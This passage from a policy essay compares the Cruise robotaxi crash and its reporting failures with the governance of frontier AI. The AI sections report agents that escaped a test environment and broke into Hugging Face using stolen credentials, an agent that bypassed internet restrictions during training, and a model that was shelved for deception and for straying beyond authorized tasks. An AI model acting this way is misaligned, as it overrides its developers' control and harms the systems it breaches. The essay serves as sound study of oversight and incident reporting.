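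Whether the law would have led Cruise to disclose the dragging depends on what Cruise had to provide on October 3. A report like NHTSA's, with its instruction to describe post-crash details, would have created a duty to disclose it. The lawyers who reviewed Cruise's draft would then have been advising executives who risked prison, which is a strong reason to add a sentence mentioning the dragging. A briefing might not have created that duty if officials didn't ask about the car's second movement.

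### Aviation: investigators who collect the evidence

An airline has to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board's investigators obtain the recordings directly. The airline and the manufacturer usually help, but they have to leave public statements about the investigation to the board.

This system would probably have exposed the dragging to officials on October 3 or within a few days, because investigators would have requested the car's data and interviewed the remote assistance contractors. The restriction on public statements would also have barred Cruise from telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. The NTSB can investigate road crashes, as it did in Tempe, but it selects only a few and could not take on thousands of robotaxi reports a year. A rule would therefore have to limit investigations to the most serious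 crashes, such as any in which a robotaxi badly injures a pedestrian.

Aviation also protects people who report mistakes. Pilots, mechanics and others can send confidential reports to a program run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so it would not have applied to the events of October 2. A similar program could have helped earlier by giving the former employee who recalled that Cruise's cars could not detect objects low to the ground an alternative to telling a manager or a journalist. Britain's act adopts only one part of the aviation model, the use of inspectors who investigate crashes without assigning blame.

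### China: data sent straight to the authorities

China's 2021 rules for road tests require a company to tell local authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. As in the United States, the company writes this account. The Ministry of Transport's December 2023 trial guidelines for commercial services go further, calling for vehicles to send key operating data to the local transport authority in real time and to store at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash.

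A live feed of speed and position would have shown that Cruise's car stopped, moved and stopped again. It would not have shown the person underneath, but an official who looked at it on October 3 would have had a reason to ask why the car had moved. China's storage rule, like California's, sets no minimum for how long a car must keep recording after a crash. China also has no public crash database comparable to NHTSA's, so its system gives officials more information than the American one does but gives outsiders much less.

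A government could require crash recordings without adopting constant monitoring. Cruise had the full video within hours of the crash, but the DMV did not receive it until October 13. If Cruise had been required to send every regulator the same unedited video, including the minutes after the impact, the DMV could have seen the dragging on the first day, whatever the company's staff said.

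## What the case can teach about deploying other AI systems

Before the October 2023 crash, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings drew lessons for other kinds of AI from driverless cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which she wrote after a period as NHTSA's senior safety adviser. A car's software uses patterns in labeled images to guess what is on the road, much as a language model, the software behind a chatbot, uses patterns in text to guess the next word. Cummings expected both kinds of software to fail in similar ways.

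### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it can stay hidden until the wrong situation arises. The dragging fits this argument well. Nobody at Cruise decided on October 2 to drive on with a pedestrian under the car, but the company had earlier adopted a rule that let a car move after hitting a person with its side.

She also warned that failures are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking for no obvious reason.

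Cummings drew two other lessons from earlier Cruise crashes. In the June 2022 collision with a Prius, the Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that the Prius would also turn, which was physically impossible at that speed. She concluded that software that guesses well in ordinary conditions can still lack judgment under uncertainty. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its model represented the bus as normal length and rejected lidar data that showed it correctly. She took this as a reason to keep updating models as conditions change.

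Cummings's last lesson is that a system can cause trouble well beyond its own task. About 20 Cruise cars once lost their connection to the remote center and caused a huge traffic jam. She gives a newer example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. In the slides *Deploying AI*, she applies all five lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker."

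Language models can now do much that she thought beyond them in 2023. In the 2026 interview, she argues instead that models are unfit to control weapons or nuclear reactors because they may answer the same question differently each time. Developers can switch off most of that variation, but this doesn't make a model safer if it then gives the same wrong answer every time.

Cummings wanted agencies to set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits accordingly, because she expected unsupervised companies to cut corners to reach the market. She opposed a ban and called even demands for a pause irresponsible. But Cruise had every permit it needed on October 2. The DMV could use the permits to take Cruise's cars off the road afterward, but the permit process had not uncovered the fault beforehand. Regulators also need a standard for granting permits, and in *Missy Cummings*, a Center for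 Auto Safety podcast interview, she said she didn't think anyone knew what "safe enough" meant for driverless cars. She disclosed in the interview that she sometimes does paid work for California.

Her lessons are mostly about how the technology fails. The Cruise case also shows how a company can make a failure worse afterward by carrying on and keeping quiet about it. AI developers faced similar choices in 2026.

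### Stopping while rivals carry on

Cruise's leaders decided within a day of the crash not to ground the fleet, and the DMV stopped them three weeks later. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, apparently without an order from any regulator.

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explained that it had reduced the agents' safeguards to test their hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

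OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* argues that more capable models are riskier to develop and test even inside the company, so monitoring and security have to stay ahead of them.

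The second pause was broader. After an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would no longer allow such models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

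OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

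In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models outgrew its safeguards. It argued in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

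Anthropic's argument follows the same logic as the racing models. Robotaxis offer some evidence against the argument, because Waymo tested for longer than Cruise and outlasted it. But Waymo could benefit from Cruise's failure because most of the damage fell on Cruise. If a careless AI developer caused a national disaster, a rival that had waited to deploy would suffer along with everyone else.

OpenAI's pauses don't settle the question either, since they lasted about 26 days in total and did not stop all its work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the September pause came "at a real competitive cost," but OpenAI published no figure. Its new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The Next Web reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed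 supply of computers, that work would run at about 83 percent of its former speed, losing two months of work over a year.

The pauses still compare well with Cruise's decision to keep driving. Their main weakness is that OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. Cruise's settlement with NHTSA required it to state in advance what results would make it shrink its fleet, and an AI developer could similarly commit in advance to stopping a training run if it saw certain results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal, and concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability adds complexity.

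### Telling outsiders

Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA whether or not it thought the car was at fault. Comparable duties for AI developers are recent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

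| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order, since June 2025 | Death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian struck | 5 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
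| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. NHTSA's order generally applies once a car has hit something, so there is little room to dispute whether a crash is covered. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injuries from a model that is out of control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

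Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in or the September escape, so whether SB 53 covered them would depend on what counts as deception and how much the risk had risen. OpenAI would be the first to judge both. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the Hugging Face case more easily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets such legal requirements, notes that OpenAI's own safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Staff could therefore treat an event as grave under one definition and not the other.

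SB 53 also repeats some weaknesses of the American crash rules. The company writes the report, which needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than NHTSA fined Cruise for its two incomplete reports. A simpler trigger for reporting would help, such as a model reaching a computer system that its developer had tried to keep it out of. Companies would then have to report an incident before arguing about its significance.

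OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face break-in than Cruise was about the dragging. It disclosed the incident and brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact at the company.

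OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Jasmine Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Mikita Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.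 In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about a model to the press and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The stated reasons differ from person to person, which makes a single explanation less likely, and a company can have legitimate grounds to dismiss people who also raise safety concerns. But even if OpenAI's decision was fair, its silence about specifics is harmful, because employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might end their careers have good reason to say less. At Cruise, more than 100 employees attended a discussion of the dragging, yet nobody called the DMV to correct the briefing.

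SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but the list does not include outside evaluators. A written agreement could partly address this by stating what employees may tell an evaluator and by giving the evaluator direct access to the logs, as the NTSB gets an aircraft's recorders.

### A shared measure

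In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. They also defended competition, saying it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

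Such limits need a common scale, and ordinary AI tests become outdated too quickly to provide one. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

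OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Suppose a text has N words, and the model gave probability p₁ to the first word that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

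A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model that gives each one a probability of one in three has a perplexity of 3.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last point is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with little change in their perplexity.

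A company under a limit would want its model to look less capable, and could also game the test easily by training the model to predict the test text badly. Even honest companies could get different results for equally good models, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If two models give the same page the same overall probability, but one splits it into 250 pieces and the other into 200, the first could have a perplexity of 7.4 and the second 12.2. Measuring per character would fix this problem but would not prevent gaming.

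A crash rate measures harm, whereas perplexity at best estimates ability. A perplexity limit is more like the cap that the DMV put on Cruise's fleet in August 2023, but a regulator can count cars and has no such simple way to check ability. Altman and Brockman's condition for the first limit, that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, is closer to a safety test. Constantin points out that they did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary by the education writer Stephen Downes, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." That criticism is harsh but reasonable until someone proposes a specific number for the limit.

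### Agreement among rivals

If companies fear being careful alone, the obvious solution is to slow down together. Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support." But The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every leading developer to agree would be hard.

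An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

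US antitrust law requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by rivals is not enough to establish one. Public statements that AI should slow down therefore seem a weak basis for the suit. A signed pact with shared limits would be much easier to challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

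Courts have reason to be wary when rivals agree to slow down. Such an agreement may delay safety improvements along with everything else, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is meant to improve safety or to spare the companies from competing. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial.

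Agreements on how to measure safety carry less antitrust risk than agreements to produce less. Robotaxi researchers wrote the RAVE checklist for comparing crash rates, which doesn't limit how many cars a company can run, and AI developers could share incident reports and test methods in the same way. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government can also impose a limit on every company, so that the companies don't need to agree on one themselves. OpenAI's policy paper on cyber defense calls for both collective action and government measures that change companies' incentives.

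### Where the comparison fails

The DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day because they needed its permit. No American agency licenses AI models, and SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents but not to get approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A permit for public release also would not have covered the two escapes at OpenAI, which happened during testing and training. The DMV's remedy therefore only partly transfers to AI, though the lesson about setting conditions in advance still holds. For AI, those conditions have to include when to stop work inside the laboratory.

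Robotaxi crashes are also local, and regulators can count them per mile. AI developers have no equivalent unit. They could count tasks, but tasks differ far more than city streets do. If a developer's agents completed a million tasks without a serious escape, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, by the statistical rule for records with no deaths. A company whose agents perform ten million tasks a day could then expect up to 30 serious escapes a day. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but if one copy of a model finds a way out, thousands of other copies may be able to use it at the same moment.

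Comparing an AI system with human performance works only for jobs that people already do. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with those of its doctors, but there is no normal human rate of accidentally breaking into another company's servers. The lack of a benchmark weakens the argument for deploying early and learning from mistakes. That argument also requires each mistake to be small. Cruise's crash injured one person, and the company could correct the software before another car did the same thing. Some AI failures might be too large or too fast for that. The reasoning behind a safety case applies better to other AI systems, because an engineer can ask, before anyone gets hurt, what happens when a safeguard fails.

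Candor with outsiders matters even more for other AI systems. The Cruise crash happened on a public street in front of witnesses, and within days a reporter had heard about the dragging. Hugging Face could detect a break-in on its own servers, but an escape that harms nobody outside the laboratory may have no witnesses except the company's staff. A lower chance of discovery sharply raises the penalty needed to deter concealment, but fines under SB 53 are small. Outside investigators therefore need to receive a developer's logs before the company has settled on its own interpretation of them.
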